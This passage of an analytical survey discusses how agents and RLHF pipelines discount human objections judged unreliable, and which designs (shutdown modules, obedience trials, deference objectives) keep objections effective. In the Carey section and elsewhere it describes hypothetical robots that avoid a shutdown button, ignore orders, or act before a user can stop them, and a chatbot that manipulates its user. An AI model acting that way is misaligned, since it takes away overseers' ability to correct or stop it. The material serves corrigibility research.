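| People walked to a goal unknown to the drone | Similar distance, and several seconds faster |

The adaptive drone kept its distance when people behaved unexpectedly and flew efficiently otherwise. The walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the drone, and the test provides little evidence about encounters in which people and robots adjust to each other.

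Later work uses β in the same way. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a robot shares the road with a human-driven car. It plans for a wider range of driver actions when confidence in its predictions falls, and leaves the predictions unchanged when confidence is high. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), Lu, Bui and colleagues keep a joint belief about each person's goal and β, and let both change over time. Their example is a grocery store in which each shelf is a possible goal. A shopper whose path makes no sense if she wants bread may be walking efficiently towards the milk, so the robot needs a separate estimate of β for each goal. Running the calculation on a graphics processor let the robot update its predictions 125 times a second and navigate among several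 people.

A low β therefore gives a walking person more influence over the drone's behaviour but gives an objecting user less influence over the backup agent's, because the two machines respond differently to uncertainty. The drone must avoid every place where the person might plausibly be, so uncertainty about her rules out more of its plans. The backup agent returns to what it believed before the user objected, which led it to propose the deletion in the first place. Calling β "confidence" instead of "rationality" changes neither the formula nor the resulting decision.

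### Orders that no reward can explain

Milli and colleagues tested how missing features affect obedience. In their simulations, a person ordered a robot to take one of ten actions at each step, and her reward depended on ten features of each action. She followed the Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 2, or a β of 0.5. The robot estimated her reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made her past orders most probable. The researchers varied how many of the features the robot knew about.

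The robot obeyed less often when its model was missing features than when its model was right, and it could do worse than a robot that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than with the right model and still eventually gained as much as possible from its autonomy. Milli and colleagues conclude that an unsure designer should include too many features rather than too few.

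A result in the same paper helps explain why. A robot that acts on an estimated reward will never follow an order to take an action that isn't best under any possible reward. Suppose the robot knows only one feature of the ten actions. The best action must then be the one with the most or least of that feature, depending on whether the person likes it. The robot will refuse orders to take any of the other eight, however often she gives them. But with ten randomly drawn features, every action is best for some set of weights.

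The robot can disobey in this way even if it doesn't underestimate the person's rationality. Milli and colleagues proved that a wrong β doesn't change the actions of a maximum-likelihood robot, because the robot has no prior and the error only rescales its estimated reward. A wrong β can change what a Bayesian robot does, because β affects how much weight the robot gives the evidence relative to its prior. Setting β correctly would not have supplied the missing features in either case.

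Milli and colleagues also proposed a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its model, given only a single order, would have chosen the action ordered. If the match is poor, the robot assumes that its model is missing features and keeps obeying. In their simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

### When the fault lies in the agent's reward function

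Milli and colleagues removed information from the robot's model, whereas Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, supposed that programmers had made a mistake in the reward function. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot works for a human while learning what she values. In Carey's examples, the robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky path is worth 2 or −50.

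There is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this bug estimates the risky path at 2 or 54, prefers it either way, and takes it regardless of the human's orders. In 5% of cases the bug is present and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. Even if she gained the maximum of 2 in every other case, she would lose 0.6 on average.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot thinks carrying on is worth at least 2. It assumes that the human deliberately chooses the best action more than 99% of the time. But because shutting down is never best under its reward function, it can explain her order only as a rare slip. That slip is equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1, so the order has a Bayes factor of 1, and the robot's high estimate of her reliability doesn't protect her.

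Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe path and shut down any robot that doesn't take it, which earns her 0.9 on average. However, if a route avoids the button, the faulty robot takes it. The robot believes that a sensible person would never press the button, but it also assumes a human error rate of less than 1%, which is enough to give it a reason to avoid human control.

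Adjusting the reward for shutting down also has problems. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut itself down. A reward equal to what the robot would have received by carrying on works if avoiding the button lowers its total reward, but fails if avoiding the button raises that total even slightly.

These examples don't contradict the earlier off-switch theorems, because those theorems assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey chose the numbers to show what could happen, so they don't indicate how often it would. A robot that doubted its own code would also behave better. If it gave even a 1% chance to the sign being wrong, then by a rough calculation it would think a wrong sign at least as likely as a human slip to explain the shutdown order. With a possible loss of 50, it would stop.

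Carey objects to this kind of proposal because the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. Designers would need approximations, which could contain their own bugs. In his example of how the trial period can fail, a robot's software treats a better action and a worse one as the same action, and always carries out the worse one. During the trial, the human keeps ordering the better action and the robot records perfect agreement. When it starts acting on its own, it does the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the robot ignores her instructions indefinitely while its records still show perfect agreement.

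## What happens when designers lower the weight of feedback judged unreliable?

An agent that treats its user as unreliable can give her objections less weight while it works with her. A language model's developers can do something similar before deployment, when they decide how much each piece of human feedback should count in training.

### Where β sits in preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators say which of two answers to a prompt they prefer. A reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, gives the standard formula for these choices, which applies the two-option Boltzmann rule to the difference between the two scores. The formula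 fixes β at 1, so it treats every annotator as equally reliable on every question. The score has to reflect whatever else influenced the choice. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists the annotator's psychology, culture and interface among the things that a reward model compresses into one number.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It also has a parameter called β, but DPO's β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. An annotator's rationality coefficient would multiply this β in the DPO formula, so doubling either would have the same effect on the training objective.

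A language model trained in these ways has no explicit β to apply when a user objects in conversation. If a user tells it to stop deleting files, its reply depends on what it learned from the comparisons. Suppose annotators had compared a reply in which the model stops at once with one in which it argues that the folder is useless. If the designers gave little weight to annotators who preferred the first reply, the model would learn less about stopping, and this would affect how it treats every later user.

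### Scoring each preference for bias

Horter, Markham and colleagues (May 2026) tested a weighting of this kind in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. One of their examples is the Linda problem, from a classic psychology experiment. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If annotators prefer answers that contain this error, a reward model will learn to reward it.

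Horter and colleagues had a second language model, the judge, estimate the probability D that each preference reflected a cognitive bias. A logistic function turned this estimate into a separate β for each preference:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. On the larger of their two datasets they used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, which makes the function close to a switch:

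| Judge's estimate that the preference is biased | β |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

The reliability estimate applies to the answer the person chose. In the Linda problem, an answer from a statistician who avoids the conjunction fallacy keeps nearly full weight, while an answer from someone who commits the fallacy loses most of its weight.

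Both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit biases. The smaller one, BRU, has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. The larger one, CogBias, has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They generated the labels themselves to simulate a biased workforce, with three labels for the biased answer for every one for the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a language model with seven billion parameters.

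| Training | Correct answers on CogBias | Correct answers on BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| β fixed at 1 | about 1.8% | 9–10% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

On CogBias, the model trained with varying weights did much better than the untrained one, even though three-quarters of its training labels were wrong. On BRU, the gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant because the test set had only 21 questions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, an unrelated test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, hardly changed. A different base model, Qwen3-8B, also improved on CogBias, from 45.8% to 60.0%.

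### Why one β for every label made no difference

Horter and colleagues also tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a random β for each question. All did about as badly as a β of 1.

A short calculation shows why. Let d be the score of the correct answer minus the score of the biased one. For one question, with one correct label weighted β₁ and three biased labels weighted β₂, the reward model maximises

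ln σ(β₁d) + 3 ln σ(−β₂d)

where σ is the logistic curve. At d = 0 the slope of this expression is (β₁ − 3β₂)/2. The expression has a single peak, so the correct answer ends up with the higher score only if β₁ is more than three times β₂. With the same β for every label, that never happens. The best fit is then d = −(ln 3)/β, so lowering β from 1 to 0.1 stretches the gap between the scores from 1.1 to 11 and leaves the biased answer on top.

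This also explains how a model can get only 1.8% of answers right when a quarter of its labels were correct. The reward model scores the biased answer higher, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give that answer nearly every time.

Random weights rarely help, because they are as likely to favour a wrong label as a right one. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one correct label outweighs three biased ones only one time in 24. The judge's weights, by contrast, depend on the choice itself. With k at 30, the correct label outweighs the three biased ones if its bias estimate is about 0.07 lower than theirs and the threshold is halfway between the two estimates.

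Horter and colleagues also set β by the question alone, according to how likely the question was to elicit a bias. All four labels for a question then have the same weight, so the majority label still determines the answer. On BRU, this produced 9.4% correct answers, no better than the 9.9% with a β of 1.

### How much came from the judge?

The researchers repeated the CogBias experiment with different shares of biased labels:

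| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the row with equal numbers, each question has one label favoring each answer, so the labels carry no information about which answer is better. The model trained with a fixed β chose almost at random. The improvement to 82.7% must therefore have come from the judge's estimates. That accuracy is close to the judge's own, which was 82.2% on a separate set of questions.

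If β depends on which answer a person chooses, it no longer measures how often they err. In the Boltzmann model, the probabilities of choosing each of two answers must sum to 1. But if β is 0.95 when the person chooses the first answer and 0.05 when they choose the second, and the first scores 1 unit higher, the probabilities sum to 1.21. No one could choose with these probabilities, so the formula no longer models a person's choices and instead gives more weight to choices of the first answer.

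The method achieved little where the judge was inaccurate. Correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β model for the 21 bias types on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues find it encouraging that poor judging didn't worsen the results, but the fixed-β model averaged only 1.8%, so they could hardly have been worse. They also added noise to the judge's estimates and found that the resulting weights still helped more than they hurt when its accuracy was as low as 57%. That test compared only the weights and didn't train new models.

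Known answers also helped the CogBias judge. For each type of bias, the researchers used 20 annotated examples to check whether the judge's estimates pointed the wrong way, and reversed them if so. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct answers from biased ones. These steps are sensible for questions about probability, but nobody could carry them out for a dispute with no agreed answer.

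### When the dispute is about values

One of the eight biases in BRU is the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with something because of what they have already spent on it. Suppose a user tells a file-managing assistant to keep a folder because she put years of work into it. She may be committing the fallacy, or the folder may matter to her as a record of those years, and she could use the same words in either case.

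Suppose 100 annotators compare a reply that keeps the folder with one that argues for deleting it, and 90 prefer the first. Suppose also that the judge gives a bias estimate of 0.5 for preferring the first reply and 0.3 for preferring the second. With the CogBias settings, the 90 annotators have a combined weight of about 4.3 and the other 10 have about 9.5, so the reward model learns to prefer the reply that argues for deletion. At these weights, the reply with the lower bias estimate wins whenever more than about 5% of annotators prefer it. The same arithmetic recovered the correct answers in the Linda problem.

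Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences may be paternalistic. They reply that they reinterpret preferences only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may serve people well, but that a language model shouldn't absorb them unexamined, because its users may accept its answers with little question.

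The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where most people would presumably accept the correction once they saw the logic. It is weaker as a defence of the method in general, because the restriction to well-studied situations comes from the choice of test questions, and the formula doesn't enforce it. An alternative that the researchers tried would have gone some way towards doing so:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k S(c − D)))

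Here c is a threshold, like θ, and S is the judge's estimate of whether the situation invites bias. If S is 0, every preference has a β of 0.5 whatever the person chose, so the judge can't favour one side. Horter and colleagues dropped S because it lowered accuracy on BRU from 54.6% to 50.2%. Every question in BRU contains a trap, but most ordinary preferences don't involve one, so the test couldn't show how much S would help with them. Even with S, a designer would rely on the judge to recognise where its own opinion should count.

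The method also assumes that people have true preferences, which bias may hide. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues dispute this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave responses without holding a real opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from contextual cues. They argue that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training AI. If an annotator has no settled view, giving her answer a low weight may be reasonable, but raising the weight of the opposite answer doesn't recover anything she believed.

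Giving every preference the same weight isn't neutral either, because it leaves annotators' biases uncorrected. In *Human feedback is not gold standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found that an answer's assertiveness skewed how annotators perceived factual errors. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. The case for correcting this bias is strong because someone can check the facts independently, unlike the value of a folder.

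### Weights that don't depend on the answer

To tell whether a weighting method is paternalistic, designers can ask whether a person's feedback would have counted as much if she had given the opposite answer. Several methods pass this test because they set the weight by who answers or what the question is.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give each teacher a known β and let the learner choose whom to ask. In their simulation, the learner could consult 21 teachers, with β from 0 to 4, to work out how much diners cared about cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness. It did better when it chose the teacher whose answer would teach it most than when it always asked the most rational one. The learner began with reliable teachers, who quickly showed which features were good or bad, and later turned to less reliable ones, whose occasional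 mistakes revealed how large the differences were.

The simulation assumed all the teachers wanted the same thing. Barnett and colleagues note that real diners may disagree because their tastes differ, and leave that case to future work. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to teachers who differ in how much they cost to consult.

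A person can be reliable on one subject and not on another. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, therefore make β depend on both the teacher and the question. Each of their four simulated teachers is most reliable in one region of the task and less so further away from it. The learner trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart or to make a simulated figure walk:

| How the learner chose a teacher | Final reward, balancing | Final reward, walking |
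|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 | 259 |
| The most expert for each question | 756 | 890 |

These are averages of five runs, and the results for balancing varied widely. The learner chose the best teacher by looking up β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out nobody could do with real people. Their method is an extreme form of weighting because it gives no weight to the teachers it passes over. A designer who applied it to the folder would have to decide what counts as expertise, because the engineer who may know best whether a backup is redundant knows less than the user about whether she would miss it.

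*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the standard formula to account for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match her true preferences. Horter and colleagues describe this as weighting by difficulty, which is estimated from signals such as time spent or from a model's predictions. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models favored factual accuracy more than models trained with existing methods did. If all the answers to a hard question lose equal weight, the majority still prevails on that question, but the question has less influence on what the model learns overall. This could matter for objections, because people may find questions about values hard even when they care a great deal about the outcome.

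All of these methods give an annotator's objection the same weight as they would have given her approval. If the designer wrongly rates her as unreliable, her feedback can still be ignored, but not because of whether she objected or approved.

### Weights that depend on agreement

A designer who doesn't know an annotator's β in advance has to estimate it, usually from the annotator's answers. Liu and colleagues' method sets the weight by the annotator's background, so once the model has learned that weight, her next answer doesn't change it. But the weight depends on how well past answers from people with her background fit a reward that everyone is assumed to share. A group that disagrees with the majority can therefore receive a negative weight, and the model then treats each of its votes for a reply that stops as evidence that arguing is better.

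Other methods weight individual labels by agreement. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each annotator's reliability, infer a "ground truth" label for each comparison, and concentrate training on comparisons where annotators agree. They report better results than widely used RLHF methods on alignment benchmarks. They acknowledge in their summary that some tasks are subjective and that people may apply different standards, but their method reduces the influence of comparisons where annotators disagree for these reasons.

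*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) alternates between two steps. It estimates the probability that each label matches the true preference, then uses these probabilities as weights to update both the language model and its estimates of each annotator's reliability. A simplified calculation shows what this can do to a dissenter. Let p be the model's current probability that the answer she chose is better, and let q be the probability that her labels match the true preference. By Bayes' rule, the weight of her label is

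w = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose the model is 90% confident about every comparison, she agrees with it half the time, and her estimated reliability starts at 80%. After each round, the average weight of her labels becomes her new reliability. If the model's own opinions stay fixed, the weights change as follows:

| Round | Her estimated reliability | Weight when she agrees with the model | Weight when she disagrees |
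|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The estimated reliability of an annotator who disagrees with the model approaches 50%, the same as a coin toss, although she may have answered every question carefully and consistently. An agent that judges its user by whether she agrees with it uses the same circular reasoning, but here the result becomes part of the model's training. In the full method, the model's judgments also change, so enough dissenters could shift them towards their own view, though a few among many annotators would probably have little effect.

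Xu, Ye and colleagues give each comparison its own probability that an outside factor flipped the annotator's choice. If such an estimate depends on which answer the annotator chose, it raises the same problem as the bias judge, because a designer has to decide which preferences look flipped.

| Method | What sets the weight | Could the opposite answer have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | The teacher | No |
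| Daniels-Koch and Freedman | The teacher and the question | No |
| Singhal and colleagues | The expected reliability of the feedback | No, if it depends only on difficulty |
| Liu and colleagues | The annotator's background | Only while the model is learning the weights |
| Huang and colleagues | Agreement among annotators | Yes |
| *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* | Agreement with the model, and the annotator's record | Yes |
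| Horter and colleagues | The judge's view of the chosen answer | Yes |

### Whose feedback loses weight?

The experiments by Horter, Barnett, Daniels-Koch and their colleagues used simulated people, so they can't show which real annotators would lose influence. But we can predict from the formulas that weighting by agreement will work against people whose views are rare in the pool of annotators, and that weighting by background can work against a whole group at once. Liu, Shi and Sun point to PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, as an example of how much annotators differ in religion, education and employment. They treat the variation between users as scientifically informative rather than a nuisance, and argue that a designer must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, a separate one for each group or person, or a compromise that is robust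 to their differences.

When a judge sets the weights, feedback counts for less if it comes from people whose choices resemble what the judge treats as error. Judges also vary in reliability. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who can we trust?* that language models used as evaluators gave inconsistent probabilities when comparing answers, and that their performance varied considerably between tasks. They propose a reliability parameter for each judge, learned without human labels. This may improve a ranking of texts, but designers must then decide which judges to trust instead of which annotators, still without an outside standard.

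Some annotators do deserve less weight. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* describes a method for estimating each crowdworker's competence along with the rewards under the Boltzmann model, since some workers lack the relevant knowledge or answer carelessly to earn more money. Giving their answers equal weight would be unfair to the people who took care. But it is hard to tell a spammer from a dissenter when both disagree with the majority. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest inferring expertise from how much a teacher's responses vary between similar questions. This would separate people who click at random, and so contradict themselves, from people with unusual but consistent values. It would not separate the latter from people who make the same mistake every time.

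## How could an agent be kept from discounting justified objections?

Designers who weight feedback by its apparent reliability need an outside standard to tell a mistaken objection from a justified one, and there rarely is one in disputes about values. Several proposals therefore try to protect objections even when the agent's estimate of β is wrong. Some change how the agent learns from what people say, and others make it stop when told to, regardless of what it believes.

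### Learning from orders without a prior

Milli and colleagues compared robots that learn a person's values from her orders in different ways. The robot that is optimal under a correct model combines the orders with a prior and acts on the average of its posterior. A maximum-likelihood robot has no prior and picks the reward weights that make her past orders most probable. In both cases the person values an action a at θ·φ(a), where φ(a) lists the action's features and θ says how much she cares about each. Under the Boltzmann rule,

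P(order a) ∝ exp(β θ·φ(a))

The fit depends only on the product βθ. If her true coefficient is β and the robot assumes β′, its estimate of the weights becomes

θ̂′ = (β/β′) θ̂

A maximum-likelihood robot that assumes a β ten times too low therefore estimates rewards ten times too large, but it still ranks the actions in the same order and chooses the same one. The posterior-mean robot is not robust in this way because its prior fixes the scale of θ. Milli and colleagues suggest that the maximum-likelihood robot's robustness may explain why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which amounts to maximum likelihood with β set to 1, works well in practice.

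For the backup agent, the effect of dropping the prior depends on where its 99% confidence came from. If it came from the prior, a maximum-likelihood agent would never have had it, and a single stop would be enough. If it came from the user's choices, two approvals of similar deletions would outweigh one stop. Dropping the prior also discards information that may have been correct.

The protection covers only errors in a β shared by all orders. If approvals and stops have separate coefficients, an error in their ratio can still change what the agent does.

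Milli and colleagues also proved that a maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order it receives whenever some set of weights would make that order the best action. After one order, the robot can always make the order more probable by scaling up weights that favour it, so the designer has to cap their size. If the cap is high enough, the best-fitting weights give the order a probability above 50%, which makes it the best action under those weights. This robot therefore follows the first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimated reward would. A posterior-mean robot may refuse, because its prior can outweigh the order.

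With a tight cap, a wrong β matters again. Halving the assumed β has the same effect on the fit as halving the cap, and under a tight enough cap the best-fitting weights may favour an action the person didn't order.

Even a maximum-likelihood robot with the right features becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only correct orders. This is desirable if, as the model assumes, the person's values stay the same. But suppose a user approves 20 deletions while clearing an old disk, then starts a project that needs the backups. If the agent treats the backups as the same kind of folder as those it deleted, she would have to object 21 times before it estimated that she wanted such folders kept.

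### A trial period of obedience

Policy mixing is one way to slow this decline. At step n, the robot obeys without question with probability cₙ and otherwise acts on its estimate. If cₙ shrinks to zero, the robot still ends up with the largest possible advantage over blind obedience. But the extra obedience doesn't depend on whether an objection is justified. If cₙ is 1/√n and the robot's estimate goes against a justified objection at step 100, the robot has only a 10% chance of obeying it.

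Milli and colleagues' trial period is a more useful version, because the robot uses it to test its own model. It obeys every trial order and records the share, M, that it would have chosen itself after fitting its weights to that order alone. Afterwards:

- If M is below 1 − ε, the robot keeps obeying.
- If M is above 1 − ε, the robot acts on its estimated reward.

Here ε is a small tolerance. The test relies on the maximum-likelihood robot obeying first orders, so nearly every order should match if the robot's features are adequate. When the robot can't explain what the person wants, it defers to her, whereas an agent that infers a low β from the same poor fit gives her orders less weight.

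The simulated robot chose among ten actions, but the test works much less well when the user can only stop or approve an action. An agent that considers only a folder's size can then explain any single stop by supposing that the user wants to keep folders, and any single approval by supposing the opposite, so every order matches. If a user protects the folders she shares with a colleague, the agent would pass its trial perfectly and then start to overrule her. A designer could instead check whether one set of weights explains all the trial orders together. A careless user's orders would fail that check too, but the agent would then obey her more than it should.

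A large set of features can also make the test uninformative, because even irrelevant features can explain every order. Ten orders is also a short trial, since a model that can explain 90% of a person's orders has a 35% chance of matching all ten. Carey's example of a robot that confuses two actions shows that faulty software can also produce a perfect record.

### Giving the agent more possible explanations

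A maximum-likelihood robot becomes less obedient when its model is missing features and more obedient when the model includes irrelevant ones, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few. The same advice can help a Bayesian agent if the agent gives enough probability to the hypotheses that the extra features add.

Suppose the backup agent now gives a 15% probability to the user wanting to keep every shared folder, and is otherwise as confident as before. Its confidence in deleting a shared folder then starts at 84% instead of 99%. If the user stops it once, at a βu of 2, its confidence falls to 42% and it leaves the folder alone. If it had given the new hypothesis a prior probability of only 1%, it would still be about 87% confident after the stop and would delete the folder.

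This approach works only for concerns that the designer thought of or that the agent's features happen to capture. If the extra hypothesis is wrong, the agent will accept some mistaken stops until it has enough evidence to rule the hypothesis out.

### A lower limit on β for objections

A designer could forbid the agent to treat an objection as less reliable than some minimum. This is a design option that follows from the Bayes factor, not a proposal from Milli and colleagues. With equal stakes, the minimum determines how confident an agent can be and still change its decision after one stop:

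| Minimum βu for an objection | Highest confidence that one objection can overturn |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88% |
| 4.6 | 99% |
| 6.9 | 99.9% |

The agent that thought its user equally likely to be competent or random was still 97% confident in the deletion after one stop. Setting a minimum βu of 5 rules out the random user, and the same stop then lowers the agent's confidence to 40%. But no fixed minimum works for every agent, since a sufficiently confident one can still dismiss the objection. A minimum β alone also gives little protection at low stakes, where βu is small even if β is high. The designer would do better to set a minimum Bayes factor.

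The agent has to apply the limit when it predicts its response to a stop as well as when it responds. If it knows it must obey a stop but still expects the user to err 12% of the time, it expects to lose 0.11u by waiting, so it has a reason to delete the folder before she can stop it. If it also uses the limit in its predictions, it will leave the veto in place, but it will have a false model of her. It will treat her accidental stops as strong evidence about what she values and may draw false conclusions about other folders.

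The next table shows how much value an agent loses by honouring every stop. The figures are original calculations of the average value per proposed deletion, again with equal stakes, for agents whose proposals are good 99% or 70% of the time.

| Whose stops the agent honours | 99% of deletions good | 70% of deletions good |
|---|---|---|
| A user with a βu of 2 | 0.87u | 0.58u |
| A toddler pressing at random | 0.49u | 0.20u |
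| An impostor who stops everything | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody's | 0.98u | 0.40u |

A limit that makes a single objection enough to stop the agent protects the user if the agent is overconfident, but it also lets the toddler and the impostor stop it. Because the limit applies only to objections, the impostor can block deletions but can't order them. That risk is tolerable when the agent is deleting old backups, but serious when it is driving a car on a motorway, where a sudden stop could kill someone.

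No value of β deals well with impostors, who may be perfectly rational but have different goals. Checking who is speaking addresses this problem more directly. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that keeps an agent from resisting when "authorized parties" change its goals. The proofs cover a large set of non-hostile environments, and Holtman warns that hostile ones may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features. An identity check would also exclude the toddler, but not an authorised owner who is drunk or half asleep.

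### Keeping the dispute out of the estimate

Another option is to estimate β only from evidence unrelated to the current dispute, such as calibration tasks. The user's disagreement could then no longer lower the agent's estimate of her rationality.

This gives more weight to a user's later objections, but not to her first. If the agent starts with even odds that she is competent or random, her first objection has a Bayes factor of 2.9 either way, because the factor depends on the agent's estimate of her error rate before she objects, averaged over those two possibilities. Her objection to the next folder also has a factor of 2.9, instead of 1.07. If she keeps objecting to the first folder, judging it afresh each time, the agent changes its decision after five objections instead of seven.

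Good calibration results help more. If the agent considers only these two types of user, eight correct answers in a row on tasks with known answers make it confident enough in her competence that a single stop overturns its 99% belief. The toddler would soon fail such tasks and lose influence over the car. The agent would give the impostor whatever β it had measured for the owner, so this design also needs an identity check.

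An unbiased estimate of the user's error rate doesn't guarantee that a justified objection succeeds. If calibration shows that the user does err 12% of the time, one objection from her still leaves the agent 93% confident, so it deletes the folder. Calibration removes the agent's circular reasoning about her reliability, but the agent's prior may still be wrong.

### A stop that bypasses the agent's beliefs

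Carey argues that shutdown shouldn't depend on the agent reaching the right conclusion. People need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed, perhaps because the agent has already considered and rejected their instructions. If the button works only when the prior, the reward function and the list of actions contain no critical errors, it may fail in those cases.

Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that can override the agent's actions and is simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. These properties should hold even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. In the backup example, such a module would stop the deletion after one objection, whatever the value of β.

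Overriding the agent is easy, but Carey's examples of robots that avoid the button show why hard-coding alone isn't enough. Carey thinks a system that meets all the requirements is feasible, but doesn't construct one.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out conditions under which obedience is enough to avoid harm on average. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

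| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Obedience | The agent shuts down whenever the person asks, including any other agents it has created |
| Vigilance | The person asks whenever, on her information, shutting down has a higher expected value than carrying on |
| Caution | Shutting the agent down does no harm on average |

A short proof shows that vigilance, obedience and caution together ensure a result that is not harmful. When carrying on would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant person says stop and an obedient agent complies. In every other case, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is not harmful.

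Without caution, a backup agent could encrypt the user's files so that only it can open them. She might then have good reason never to shut it down, and she would still be vigilant even if she tolerated almost anything it did.

A vigilant person stops every bad action, however many good ones she also stops. This is very different from having a high β. The nervous user who stops 99% of bad deletions and 80% of good ones is close to vigilant, although a Bayesian agent gives her objections a Bayes factor of only 1.2. Objections from the Boltzmann user with a βu of 2 are stronger evidence, but she lets 12% of bad deletions through. No Boltzmann chooser with a finite β is fully vigilant, so Carey and Everitt's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to one. They leave open how close to full vigilance a person needs to be.

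Carey and Everitt's framework also gives a reason to obey people even when an agent can work out what they want. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. Because it has inferred her values correctly, it still shuts down whenever that is best for her. But if she simply wants to be obeyed, the same policy leaves her worse off than if the chatbot had shut down. They prove that an agent avoids this kind of failure across all changes in her values and behaviour that preserve her vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures that she is vigilant.

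Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises an ordinary reward subject to the three conditions. But the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the person's true values, and a designer who could write those down would have much less need for her instructions. They suggest approximations, such as having other AI systems debate a plan in front of her, or penalising actions that are hard to reverse. Shutdown is also hard to define for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other agents.

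### Ranking deference above the task

An agent can also have a direct reason to wait that doesn't depend on what it expects to learn. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses five objectives in order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and the task. The deference objective gives the agent 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off. The agent maximises a weighted sum of all five, with weights α₁ to α₅ that satisfy

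α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

where B is the largest possible gain or loss from the task. The inequality means that nothing the agent could gain on the other objectives would make up for failing to wait. For example, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy it if B is 1. Acting without permission would cost the agent 14 on deference and could gain it at most 13 elsewhere. The 0.11u that the backup agent hoped to save by not asking is far too small to matter.

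The result holds regardless of how likely the human is to choose correctly or how the two sides share information, so it also covers the games in which a robot bypassed a perfectly rational person because it knew something she didn't. If the agent must learn the five objectives from data, the guarantee weakens to an upper limit on the probability of failure. That limit rises with errors in learning and planning and falls as the gaps between the weights widen.

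The paper also proves that an agent can meet the conditions for accepting correction and still do harm on average, for instance if the person approves harmful actions. To rule this out, the paper assumes vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt do. An agent that always waits for permission would also do no work while its user was absent, and even a toddler at the switch would have complete control over it.

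### Learning when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) try to reduce that burden without inferring what people want. They leave a trained agent as it is and add a layer that decides, before each action, whether to "play" or "ask". At the same time, a human decides whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

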